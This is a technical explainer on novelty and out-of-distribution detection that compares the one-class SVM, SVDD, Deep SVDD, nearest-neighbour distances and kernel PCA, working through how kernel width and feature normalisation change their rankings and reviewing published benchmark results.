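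In the circle example, ν is 50%, which lies between the 40% of vectors that are outside and the 60% that are support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that both shares converge to ν as the training data grows, under mild conditions on the kernel and the distribution.

At ν = 1, the constraints force every weight to equal 1/n. The score then depends on the unweighted average of the similarities, which for an RBF kernel is a standard density estimate up to a constant factor. At small ν, most weights are zero, including those of vectors deep inside the region, so the weighted sum no longer approximates the density.

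### A test on handwritten zeros

Platt and colleagues tried the method on small images of handwritten digits, using an RBF kernel on the pixels. They trained it on zeros alone and tested it on new zeros and on the other nine digits:

| | ν = 50% | ν = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Training zeros outside the boundary | 49% | 4% |
| Training zeros that are support vectors | 50% | 6% |
| New zeros accepted | 44% | 91% |
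| Other digits accepted | 0% | 7% |

The training shares lie on either side of ν, as the ν-property requires. The boundary rejected slightly more of the new zeros, 56% at ν = 50% and 9% at ν = 5%, because it had adapted to the particular zeros in the training set. Setting ν to 5% therefore does not guarantee that the detector will accept 95% of normal inputs. A detector that must meet that target needs a threshold set on held-out data instead of ρ.

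Moving the threshold to accept 95% of new zeros instead of 91%, with the same weights, would accept at least as many other digits, so the FPR95 would be at least 7%. Zeros are also an easy normal class, since most of them have much the same shape.

### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a ball instead of separating it from the origin. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the centre c and radius R of the smallest ball that contains most of the mapped training vectors:

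minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ‖Φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Inputs that map outside the ball count as novel. Tax and Duin write C for the price of slack, which equals 1/(νn) here. The dual of this problem is

maximise Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x_i) − Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j),

with the same constraints on the weights as in the one-class SVM. Suppose now that k(x, x) has the same value κ for every input. For the RBF kernel κ is 1, because the distance from a point to itself is zero. Since the weights sum to 1, the first sum is always κ, whatever the weights are. Only the double sum is left to minimise, and that is the one-class SVM's problem. Both methods therefore find the same weights, and the ball's centre is the vector w.

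The scores agree as well. The squared distance from a mapped input to the centre is κ − 2 Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) + ‖c‖², and R² is the value of this expression on the boundary, where the sum equals ρ. Subtracting gives

‖Φ(x) − c‖² − R² = 2(ρ − Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x)),

exactly twice the one-class SVM's novelty score. Geometrically, a constant k(x, x) means that all mapped points lie on a sphere around the origin, and a hyperplane and a ball can cut the same cap from that sphere. If k(x, x) varies, as it does for plain inner products of vectors with different lengths, the two methods can disagree.

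*A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, by Chang, Lee and Lin, closes a gap in the textbook derivation of the SVDD dual. Tax and Duin set a derivative to zero, obtain R(1 − Σ_i α_i) = 0 and conclude that the weights sum to 1, but this does not follow if R is zero. Chang and colleagues prove that the dual is correct when C is greater than 1/n, which corresponds to ν below 1. When C is less than 1/n, the dual has no solution, a problem that users of their software had run into. The original problem then has a trivial solution in which the ball shrinks to the average of the mapped vectors, and every input that maps elsewhere counts as novel. Setting ν between 0 and 1 never makes C less than 1/n, although at ν = 1 a radius of zero is already one of the optimal solutions.

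### What the origin stands for

A two-class SVM has examples on both sides of its boundary, whereas a one-class SVM has normal examples on one side and only the origin on the other, in effect as its single example of novelty. Platt and colleagues acknowledge that using the origin this way is an implicit assumption about the unknown class. *One-Class Kernel Spectral Regression* (2018), which presents a related method, relies on the same assumption and states explicitly that novel samples lie around the origin and normal ones farther away.

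Without a kernel, treating the origin as the opposite of the normal class is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) gives an example of each. In recordings of brain activity, a detector may look for the P300, a response to a rare or important stimulus. A recording of all zeros contains no signal, so it is a perfect opposite of the normal class. The assumption fails for the points (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), because they surround the origin and no straight line can separate them from it. Subtracting the mean from a network's features would cause the same problem, since it centres the data on the origin.

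With an RBF kernel, a hyperplane that separates the mapped data from the origin always exists. Since k(x, x) = 1, every input maps to a point at distance 1 from the origin. Since k(x, y) is always positive, the angle between any two mapped points is less than 90°, so all of them lie on one side of the origin.

The one-class SVM's decision depends on an input x only through the inner product ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x), which is zero at the origin. With an RBF kernel, no input maps to the origin itself, so "near the origin" means that this inner product is close to zero, which happens only if x is far from every support vector. Such an input resembles nothing in the training set. The assumption is therefore much the same as the one behind the k-NN distance, and it also fails on near novelty.

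The k-NN distance keeps growing as an input moves away from unnormalised training vectors, while the one-class SVM's score never exceeds ρ, which is 0.613 in the circle example. Very distant inputs, whose similarities are all practically zero, get almost the same score, so the score cannot be used to rank them.

Ruff and colleagues describe the implicit assumption differently in their review, as novel inputs being spread evenly over the data space. They show the connection for a ball in the original space, without a kernel. If novel inputs are spread evenly, the chance that one lands in the ball is the ball's share of the total volume, so the smallest ball that holds enough normal data is least likely to miss a novel input. Sun and colleagues made the same assumption to justify the nearest-neighbour threshold. A small ball in the RBF kernel's infinite-dimensional space need not correspond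 to a small region of the original space. However, as the data grows, the method converges to the smallest region that holds a share 1 − ν of the normal data, provided that the kernel narrows at a suitable rate.

Campbell and Bennett, in *A Linear Programming Approach to Novelty Detection*, object to pushing the hyperplane away from the origin, because the origin is an arbitrary point outside the data. Their method instead pulls the hyperplane towards the data. It uses a function of the same form, Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) + b, again with non-negative weights that sum to 1. But it chooses the weights and b to minimise the function's average over the training data while keeping it at zero or above for every training point.

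In its best result on data with four blood measurements per person, Campbell and Bennett's detector recognised 57 of 67 samples from people with a rare genetic disease and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 healthy ones. On vibration recordings from ball bearings, it flagged every recording of a completely broken outer ring but only 28% and 26% of recordings with two kinds of fault not used to tune it. Campbell and Bennett did not run the one-class SVM on the same data, so these results do not show whether the origin does any harm in practice. There is little reason to expect much harm with an RBF kernel, because the origin then only represents a lack of similarity.

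### Deep SVDD

The one-class SVM and SVDD take the features as they are. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD, which trains the features and the ball together. A neural network φ(x; W) with weights W replaces the kernel's mapping, and training adjusts W so that normal inputs end up close to a fixed centre c. One version keeps the radius and the setting ν:

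minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i max(0, ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖²

The last term penalises large weights across the network's layers, and λ sets its strength. A simpler version drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance to c plus the same last term. Both versions use the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − c‖² as the novelty score, and the version with a radius can also subtract R² from it. The detector does not need to store training vectors, and scoring an input takes one pass through the network.

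The reasoning behind the method is that a network can place varied normal images close together only by extracting what they have in common. Images that lack these common features should then land farther away. However, nothing in the objective rewards the network for placing novel images elsewhere. A network that sends every possible input to c makes all the distances zero, and it is useless as a detector because every input gets the same score. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify several ways in which it can happen:

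- If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero. Every input then gives the same output, and the centre moves there.
- If a layer has bias terms, constants that it adds to its output, the network can ignore the input and produce c from the constants alone.
- If a unit's output has an upper or lower limit other than zero, as a sigmoid's does, large weights can hold the unit at that limit for every training input. It then acts as a bias term for the next layer.

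They therefore fix c at the network's average output on the training data before Deep SVDD training begins, remove all bias terms and use ReLU-type units, which have no upper limit. These measures remove the known causes of complete collapse, but they do not prevent a milder form in which the network discards the details that would distinguish a novel input. According to the later review by Ruff and colleagues, other researchers have added a term that requires the network to reconstruct its input, penalised outputs that vary too little, or trained with examples of novelty. Another remedy is to freeze a network trained for a different task, which brings the method back to a boundary around fixed features.

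In the 2018 tests, each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 served in turn as the only normal class. Averaged over the ten digits, the simpler version of Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 94.8%, against 91.3% for the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel. The largest gain was on the digit 5, from 77.1% to 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 64.8%. Deep SVDD did better on cats and horses, for example, and the one-class SVM on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that images in classes where the one-class SVM did better share a global layout or colour, such as a truck with street below and sky above, which their small convolutional networks were less suited to capture.

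Ruff and colleagues chose the one-class SVM's γ using a tenth of the test images, which gave it a slight advantage. It also had a disadvantage, because its inputs were pixels reduced to fewer dimensions by a linear method, while Deep SVDD could learn its own features. Even so, learning features from 5,000 images of a single class brought no average gain on CIFAR-10. Both results are far below the roughly 99% that detectors using CLIP later reached on common one-class image benchmarks.

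## What the choice of kernel changes

The one-class SVM depends on the training data only through kernel values, so changing the kernel can make it a very different detector. With a very wide RBF kernel, it measures the distance to a single centre, and with a very narrow one, it ranks inputs in almost the same order as their distance to the nearest training vector. The k-NN distance is less sensitive to the kernel. Its ranking is the same with any RBF kernel, but L2 normalisation, which amounts to using the cosine kernel, changes it greatly.

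### Five kernels

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, offers the first four kernels in this table for its one-class SVM. The fifth, the cosine kernel, is the linear kernel applied to L2-normalised vectors. The last two columns give the kernel's value for two pairs of vectors, with γ = 0.1, b = 0 and d = 2.

| Kernel | k(x, y) | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | (2, 4) and (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
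| Linear | ⟨x, y⟩ | 5 | 20 |
| Polynomial | (γ⟨x, y⟩ + b)^d | 0.25 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | tanh(γ⟨x, y⟩ + b) | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Cosine | ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖‖y‖) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second pair is the first with both vectors doubled, so the angle between them is the same. Doubling makes the vectors more similar under the linear, polynomial and sigmoid kernels and less similar under the RBF kernel. Only the cosine kernel gives both pairs the same value. These differences mostly disappear on normalised vectors, because the inner product is then cos θ and the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so every kernel in the table depends only on the angle.

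The sigmoid function is not always a kernel in the strict sense. With γ = 1, b = 0 and the one-dimensional inputs 1 and 2, the mapped points would have lengths √tanh(1) = 0.87 and √tanh(4) = 1.00, and an inner product of tanh(2) = 0.96. No mapping can produce these values, because the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Without such a mapping, the one-class SVM's optimisation problem may have several local solutions, and the software may stop at a poor one.

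*Automated novelty detection in the WISE survey with one-class support vector machines* (Solarz, Bilicki and colleagues, 2017) compared four of these kernels on a catalogue of infrared astronomical sources, with three measurements per object. On held-out objects of known types, the RBF kernel accepted 99.98%, the sigmoid kernel 98.80%, a cubic polynomial 96.66% and the linear kernel 31.33%. This test contained no novel objects, so a detector that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The results do show that the linear kernel failed. With ν = 0.1, at most 10% of the training objects should have fallen outside the boundary, but 73% did. The ν-property can fail when the data surrounds the origin and no hyperplane separates the two, which probably happened here.

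### A very wide RBF kernel

When γ is small, the exponential is almost a straight line:

exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖x − y‖².

Since the weights α_i sum to 1, the novelty score becomes

s(x) = ρ − Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) ≈ ρ − 1 + γ Σ_i α_i ‖x − x_i‖².

Let c = Σ_i α_i x_i be the weighted average of the training vectors. Expanding the squares gives

Σ_i α_i ‖x − x_i‖² = ‖x − c‖² + Σ_i α_i ‖x_i − c‖².

The last sum is the same for every input, so as γ goes to 0, the ranking depends only on the distance from x to the single point c.

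Under the same approximation, minimising the double sum Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) is equivalent to maximising Σ_i α_i ‖x_i − c‖², which is the dual problem of SVDD with a linear kernel. In this limit, the one-class SVM therefore encloses the feature vectors themselves in the smallest ball, apart from the share that ν allows outside, and c is the centre of that ball. At ν = 1, c is the mean of the feature vectors.

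For normalised features, ‖x − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, x⟩, so the ranking depends only on the angle between x and c and matches that of a linear one-class SVM. In the earlier circle example, with training vectors at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 100° and ν = 0.5, the centre c lies in the direction of 39°. An input at 60° therefore scores as more normal than one at 12°, even though the input at 60° is 30° from the nearest training vector and the one at 12° is inside the cluster.

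### A very narrow RBF kernel

As γ grows, the similarity between any two different training vectors goes to 0, while each vector's similarity to itself stays at 1. The double sum therefore approaches Σ_i α_i². Since the weights must sum to 1, this is smallest when each equals 1/n, which never exceeds the upper limit of 1/(νn). The novelty score is then ρ minus the average of exp(−γd_i²), where d_1 ≤ d_2 ≤ … ≤ d_n are the distances from the input to the training vectors.

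The nearest vector contributes the largest term. The sum of all n terms lies between exp(−γd_1²) and n times that value, so taking logarithms gives

d_1² − (ln n)/γ ≤ −(1/γ) ln Σ_i exp(−γd_i²) ≤ d_1².

The expression in the middle ranks inputs exactly as the one-class SVM with equal weights does, and it approaches the squared distance to the nearest neighbour as γ grows. Both methods are certain to rank two inputs in the same order if their squared nearest-neighbour distances differ by more than (ln n)/γ. For 50,000 training vectors, this margin is 0.11 at γ = 100. At γ = 1 it is 10.8, so the order is not guaranteed for any two inputs on the unit sphere, where squared distances never exceed 4.

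As the kernel narrows, the one-class SVM's ranking approaches the ranking by r_1, the distance to the single nearest neighbour, rather than by r_k with a larger k. One mislabelled training image is therefore enough to make every input close to it look normal. In the circle example, a narrow kernel ranks the input at 95°, which is beside the stray vector, as less novel than the input at −40°, while r_2 does not.

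A very narrow kernel also removes the practical advantages of the one-class SVM. Every training vector has a non-zero weight, so the detector has to store all of them. The fitted boundary also becomes useless. Each training vector has a weighted similarity of 1/n, all of it from itself, and ρ takes this value. A new input that doesn't coincide with a training vector has a weighted similarity near zero, so it falls outside the boundary even if it is normal. A threshold set on held-out data can make the ranking of inputs usable, but only within the limits of numerical precision. With γ = 1,000 and a squared distance of 0.8, the similarity is e^(−800), which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Inputs whose similarities all round to zero receive the same score.

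### Equal weights at intermediate widths

When ν = 1, all training vectors have equal weight at any γ, so the one-class SVM is a kernel density estimate. It places a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√(2γ) on each training vector and sums the Gaussians.

The k-NN distance also yields a density estimate. The kernel estimate fixes a radius, through γ, and measures how much data lies within it, while the k-NN estimate fixes the number of neighbours, k, and measures the radius needed to reach them. A fixed radius may cover thousands of training vectors in a dense part of the feature space and none in a sparse part, whereas r_k shrinks where the data is dense and grows where it is sparse.

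With ν below 1 and an intermediate kernel width, the one-class SVM lies between these cases. It still sums Gaussian kernels centred on the training vectors, but gives more weight to vectors that are unlike the rest.

### Two clusters and the empty space between them

Suppose that half of the training data lies very close to −1 on a line and the other half very close to +1. By symmetry, each cluster receives half of the total weight. The midpoint, 0, is at distance 1 from both clusters, so its weighted similarity is

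½e^(−γ) + ½e^(−γ) = e^(−γ).

The centre of a cluster is at distance 0 from its own cluster and 2 from the other, which gives ½(1 + e^(−4γ)). A good detector should score the cluster centre as more normal than the midpoint, where there is no data.

| γ | Midpoint | Cluster centre | More normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.835 | midpoint |
| 0.3 | 0.741 | 0.651 | midpoint |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.509 | cluster centre |
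| 3 | 0.050 | 0.500 | cluster centre |

With u = e^(−γ), the midpoint is more normal than the cluster centres when 2u > 1 + u⁴, which factorises to (u − 1)(u³ + u² + u − 1) < 0. Since u is below 1, the second factor must be positive, which requires u > 0.544. The one-class SVM therefore scores the empty midpoint as more normal than the cluster centres whenever γ is below about 0.61. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold that accepts the centres also accepts the midpoint.

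The nearest-neighbour distance is about 0 at a cluster centre and 1 at the midpoint, so it correctly ranks the midpoint as more novel. The k-NN distance ranks them wrongly, as the wide kernel does, only if k is larger than the number of points in a cluster. The k-th neighbour of a cluster centre then belongs to the other cluster, at distance 2, while the k-th neighbour of the midpoint is still at distance 1. This problem does not arise on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, because each class has 5,000 images.

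If two clusters a distance D apart are each treated as a single point, the midpoint between them scores as more normal than their centres when γD² < 2.44. Whether a given γ makes the kernel too wide therefore depends on D. scikit-learn's *One-class SVM with non-linear kernel (RBF)*, a worked example in the library's documentation, trains on two clusters around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) with γ = 0.1. D² is 32, so γD² is 3.2, a little above the limit. With any γ below 0.076, the origin would score as more normal than the cluster centres.

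### The one-class SVM in the 2022 comparison

Sun and colleagues compared r_k with a one-class SVM on features from a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network. The SVM used an RBF kernel, with γ = 1/512 and ν = 0.5. It had an AUROC of 65.16% and an FPR95 of 52.27%, compared with 97.93% and 11.07% for r_k.

This kernel is very wide if the features were normalised. Sun and colleagues say they normalised them for r_k but don't say whether they did for the SVM. If they did, squared distances would be at most 4, so every kernel value would lie between e^(−4/512) = 0.992 and 1. The Gaussian bumps would have a standard deviation of 16 on a sphere of diameter 2. The straight-line approximation would then be almost exact, with an error of at most 0.4% of the linear term, and the detector would be nearly the same as a linear one-class SVM. The comparison would therefore have measured how well the distance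 to one centre separates normal from novel inputs, rather than what a one-class SVM with a suitable width can do.

An idealised example shows how badly a linear detector can do on ten classes. Suppose each class forms a tight cluster on the unit sphere, the ten cluster directions are at right angles to each other, and the centre c is the average of those directions. A vector at the middle of a class has an inner product of 0.10 with c, one halfway between two classes has 0.14, and one equally close to all ten has 0.32. The linear detector therefore rates an input as more normal the less clearly it belongs to any one class. With an RBF kernel and γ above about 1.3, the detector would correctly rate the middle of a class as the most normal of the three.

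The published figures fit this pattern. At the 95% threshold, the SVM rejected 47.7% of the novel inputs. Each of these scored higher than at least 95% of normal inputs, so together they account for at least 45 of the 65 points of AUROC. The other 52.3% contributed at most 20 points, so an accepted novel input scored higher than a random normal one at most 38% of the time. This share would have been about 48% if the accepted novel inputs had been indistinguishable from the accepted normal ones, which means the SVM tended to rate accepted novel inputs as more normal than the normal inputs.

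Sun and colleagues also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear too but used 50 directions instead of one. It reached an AUROC of 83.13%, so the restriction to a single centre probably mattered more than linearity.

The settings look like software defaults. PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors, defaults to an RBF kernel, ν = 0.5 and a γ of 1 divided by the number of features, which is 1/512 for these vectors. scikit-learn's default rule, "scale", also divides by the variance of all the entries in the data. The squared entries of a normalised 512-dimensional vector average 1/512, so the variance is at most 1/512 and γ is at least 1, or 512 times the value Sun and colleagues used.

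The claim that the test measured a nearly linear detector is an inference. If the features were not normalised, distances could be much larger, and γ = 1/512 might have given the kernel a reasonable width or even one that was too narrow. Either way, one setting is too little evidence for a general conclusion about the one-class SVM.

### Nearest neighbours in the kernel's space

The k-NN distance can use a kernel too. The squared distance between two mapped points is

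‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y),

which requires only kernel values. With the linear kernel, this is the ordinary squared distance. With the RBF kernel, k(x, x) and k(y, y) are both 1, and it becomes

2 − 2 exp(−γ‖x − y‖²).

The kernel distance between x and y grows with ‖x − y‖ for every γ. Each input therefore keeps the same k-th neighbour, and its kernel distance to that neighbour is an increasing function of r_k. The ranking of inputs, the AUROC and the FPR95 are the same at every width, and only the value of the threshold changes.

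The kernel width matters for the one-class SVM because the SVM's score sums kernel values from many training vectors, and γ determines how much distant vectors count relative to near ones. The k-th distance depends on a single training vector, so γ does not change how it ranks test points. The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours combines several distances, so an RBF kernel can change its ranking. With a narrow kernel, all but the shortest distances in kernel space approach √2, and the mean depends mainly on how many neighbours are very close.

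Polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of neighbours when vectors differ in length. They usually preserve the order on normalised vectors, because k(x, x) is constant and k(x, y) normally rises with the cosine. The squared inner product, ⟨x, y⟩², is an exception because it places opposite vectors at distance zero.

The cosine kernel gives the distance between the normalised vectors, which can reverse the order of neighbours. Before normalisation, (2, 0) is 1.41 from (1, 1) and 8 from (10, 0). After normalisation, (2, 0) and (10, 0) coincide, and (1, 1) is 0.77 away from them.

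### Why normalisation matters so much

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on the ImageNet network with contrastive training. Normalising the features lowered the FPR95 of r_k by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%. Without normalisation, about 99.5% of novel images passed as normal. Random guessing would pass 95%, so the unnormalised distance was somewhat misleading at this threshold.

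The cause is that the feature vectors were longer for normal images than for novel ones. Two vectors of length L at an angle θ are 2L sin(θ/2) apart, so long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a normal input and its k-th neighbour both have length 12 and are 25° apart. The distance between them is 5.2. If a novel input and its k-th neighbour both have length 3 and are at right angles, their distance is only 4.2, so the novel input appears more normal. Scaling every vector to length 1 changes the distances to 0.43 and 1.41, which correctly ranks the novel input as more novel.

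Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found clear differences in length between normal and novel feature vectors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Normalisation stops these differences from distorting distances, but it also discards the lengths, which a detector could use directly if novel inputs tend to have shorter vectors.

### The linear one-class SVM and its open side

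A linear one-class SVM on unnormalised features uses the lengths. Its novelty score is

s(x) = ρ − ⟨w, x⟩ = ρ − ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between x and w. Of two inputs in the same direction less than 90° from w, the longer one is more normal. The origin, which in general is an arbitrary stand-in for novelty, is then a sensible one, because novel inputs really do lie closer to it. The large difference in length that ruins the unnormalised k-NN distance can help this detector. The advantage depends on the network, however, and would turn into a disadvantage where novel inputs had longer vectors.

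The drawback of a linear kernel is that the accepted region is a half-space, which extends infinitely far beyond the training data. Multiplying an accepted vector by 100 makes it score as more normal. Hein and colleagues proved that softmax confidence in ReLU networks has a similar flaw. An RBF kernel avoids the problem because every similarity falls to zero far from the data. Normalising the vectors to unit length also avoids it, because the accepted region is then only a cap of the sphere.

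Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues (2016), in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, close the open side with a second hyperplane parallel to the first. Their detector accepts an input only if

ρ₁ ≤ ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ ≤ ρ₂.

The region between the hyperplanes is the slab. Training finds w, ρ₁ and ρ₂ together. As in the ordinary method, slack lets some training vectors fall outside; ν₁ controls this on the lower side and ν₂ on the upper. Each training vector has two weights, one for each hyperplane, and w is the sum of the mapped vectors, each multiplied by the difference between its two weights. A vector at or beyond the upper hyperplane can therefore have a negative coefficient in the score.

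An upper limit can also help with an RBF kernel. In the example of two clusters with γ = 0.1, the empty midpoint has a similarity of 0.905 and the cluster centres 0.835. A single lower threshold cannot accept the centres and reject the midpoint, but adding an upper limit of 0.87 makes this possible. However, when Fragoso and colleagues fitted a slab with an RBF kernel to a single cluster of 1,500 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, the accepted region was doughnut-shaped, and the detector rejected the points closest to the mean. They defend this by arguing that points very close to the mean are rare, especially in high dimensions. But such a point is the most typical example of the class in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see why a detector should flag it.

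Fragoso and colleagues scored both methods with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. The first test took each of the 26 capital letters in turn as the normal class, with each letter described by 16 measurements. The second did the same for 20 kinds of object in photographs, with the photographs described by a hand-designed image feature with at least 2,304 entries. The table gives the median coefficient over the classes.

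| Data and kernel | One-class SVM | Slab SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, linear | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Letters, RBF | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Objects, linear | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Objects, RBF | 0.14 | 0.09 |

With a linear kernel, the second hyperplane improved results on both datasets, as expected from the argument about the open side, but they remained poor. With an RBF kernel, it improved results on the letters but worsened them on the objects. Part of the gain may come from how Fragoso and colleagues chose the settings. They maximised the share of normal inputs accepted, which favours boundaries so loose that almost every input passes, and a detector with a single hyperplane has no other way to reject an input. The paper also covers three other kernels, but each method's figures for them are identical on the two datasets, which suggests a copying error.

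### Kernel PCA with a cosine-Gaussian kernel

The one-class SVM uses a single direction, w, in the kernel's space, whereas Fang and colleagues use many and derive their kernel from the k-NN detector.

Their method builds on PCA, which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most. A detector can keep the first q of these directions, project a new vector onto them, and measure what the projection loses. If U is the matrix whose columns are the q directions and μ is the mean training vector, this reconstruction error is

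e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖.

Normal vectors should lie close to the space that the q directions span, and so have small errors, while novel vectors should lie farther from it. PCA applied directly to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 works badly, with an FPR95 of 84.4%. Fang and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace separates normal from novel features well, so they apply PCA after a kernel's mapping Φ instead.

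To choose the kernel, they split the method of Sun and colleagues into two parts. The first is L2 normalisation, which corresponds to the cosine kernel. The second is the Euclidean distance between normalised vectors, which the Gaussian (RBF) kernel preserves in the sense that its value depends only on this distance. Applying one after the other gives the cosine-Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ ‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖²).

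The procedure normalises each training vector, applies an approximation of the Gaussian kernel's infinite-dimensional feature map, and runs PCA on the mapped vectors. A new input goes through the same normalisation and mapping, and its PCA reconstruction error is the novelty score.

This score is related to the nearest-neighbour distance. Projection never lengthens a vector, so for any training vector z_i,

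e(z) ≤ e(z_i) + ‖Φ(z) − Φ(z_i)‖.

If a training vector has a small error, any input very close to it must therefore have a small error too. But an input can also be far from every training vector and still lie in the space that the principal directions span, and the detector will then accept it.

Fang and colleagues compared several kernels on the ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁), resembles the Gaussian kernel but uses the sum of absolute differences between entries. The figures are averages over four novel datasets.

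| Kernel | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Polynomial | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| Laplacian | 94.8% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 83.9% |
| Cosine-polynomial | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Cosine-Laplacian | 62.5% | 80.6% |
| Cosine-Gaussian | 48.6% | 87.5% |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. Fang and colleagues explain this through PCA's centring step, which subtracts the mean of the normal features from every input. This mean is a poor reference point for novel features if their lengths are very different from those of the normal features. Normalisation brings the means of the normal and novel features closer together.

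The Gaussian kernel may have failed without normalisation simply because γ was too large. Its AUROC was between 50.3% and 50.8% on each of the four datasets, close to the 50% expected by chance. Fang and colleagues note that when γ is large, all kernel values are close to zero, the mapped vectors are nearly orthogonal, and PCA becomes meaningless. A γ that suits normalised distances, which lie between 0 and 2, could easily be far too large for unnormalised distances, which have no fixed upper limit. If so, the experiment shows that normalisation makes the kernel width easier to set, not that a Gaussian kernel is useless without it.

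The gain from adding the Gaussian kernel to the cosine kernel was consistent across four networks. These are the FPR95 values, with the k-NN distance on the same features for comparison:

| Normal data and training | k-NN distance | Cosine | Cosine-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 30.8% | 37.8% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.1% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 54.0% | 58.4% | 48.6% |
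| ImageNet, contrastive | 38.5% | 35.5% | 32.1% |

The cosine-Gaussian version beat the k-NN distance by three to six points each time. The cosine kernel on its own did so only with contrastive training. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 74% of the Places365 scenes as familiar, compared with 51% for the k-NN distance.

A suitable kernel helped PCA in these results, but Fang and colleagues did not test whether it would help the one-class SVM. The results also depend on γ, which sets the kernel's width. A very small γ brings the method back to PCA on the normalised features, and a very large one makes it meaningless, so Fang and colleagues recommend tuning the width carefully for each normal dataset. The k-NN distance, from which they derived the kernel, has no width to tune.

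Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection: Non-linear Kernel Selection and Approximation* and reduced the FPR95 on the ordinary ImageNet network from 48.6% to 38.2%. They kept the kernel but changed how they approximated its mapping, using 2,048 selected training images. They chose the images on which the classifier's logits were lowest overall, which they expect to lie near the edge of the normal data. The FPR95 was 49.9% with images drawn at random and 58.2% with the images that had the highest logits overall, so the improvement comes from information in the classifier's output and not from the kernel.

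The new approximation also weakens an earlier conclusion. Fang and colleagues write that adding a Laplacian kernel to the cosine kernel brings no gain, but with the selected images, adding it lowered the FPR95 from 58.4% to 54.1%. The Gaussian kernel was still the better addition, though a kernel's results evidently depend on how one approximates it.

On a vision transformer trained for ImageNet, the k-NN distance had an FPR95 of 56.8%, compared with 51.3% for the first approximation of the cosine-Gaussian kernel and 41.9% for the second. Müller and Hein's method, which uses the Mahalanobis distance on L2-normalised features without a kernel, had an FPR95 of 40.3% on the same network.

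## What the two scores miss about the shape of clusters

The k-NN distance and the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel both treat distance the same way in every direction and in every part of the feature space. A common criticism is that they therefore ignore the geometry of normal clusters, which can differ in density, be longer in some directions than in others, belong to different classes, or lie on curved surfaces. In most of these cases, the harm depends on how many reference vectors lie near an input.

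### Clusters of different density

Suppose the reference set contains a tight cluster, where each vector is about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, and a loose cluster, where this spacing is about 1. New normal inputs have about the same spacing as the cluster they belong to, so a single threshold has to be slightly above 1 to accept those from the loose cluster. An input 0.9 from the tight cluster then passes as normal, although this distance is nine times that cluster's usual spacing. A threshold of 0.5 would catch it but also reject most new inputs from the loose cluster.

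The one-class SVM can partly correct for this, because it gives more weight to vectors that are unlike the rest. Suppose a tight and a loose cluster have eleven vectors each, all 0.1 apart in the tight cluster and all 1 apart in the loose one. The clusters are far from each other, and γ = 1. A novel input is 0.9 from every vector in the tight cluster, and a new normal input is 1 from every vector in the loose one. At ν = 1, all weights are equal, and the novel input wrongly has the higher weighted similarity, 0.22 against 0.18. At ν = 0.5, the loose cluster receives 70% of the weight, and the normal input correctly has the higher similarity, 0.26 against 0.13.

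The correction fails if the loose cluster is small. With 990 tight vectors, ten loose ones and ν = 0.05, each vector's weight is at most 0.02, so the loose cluster receives at most 20% of the total weight. The novel input then has a similarity of 0.36 and the normal one has a similarity of 0.07.

### Dividing by the local spacing

The usual fix is to divide an input's distance by the spacing of the reference vectors near it. In the example, the novel input scores 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a normal input from the loose cluster scores 1/1 = 1, so one threshold now works for both clusters. The best-known method of this type is the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours.

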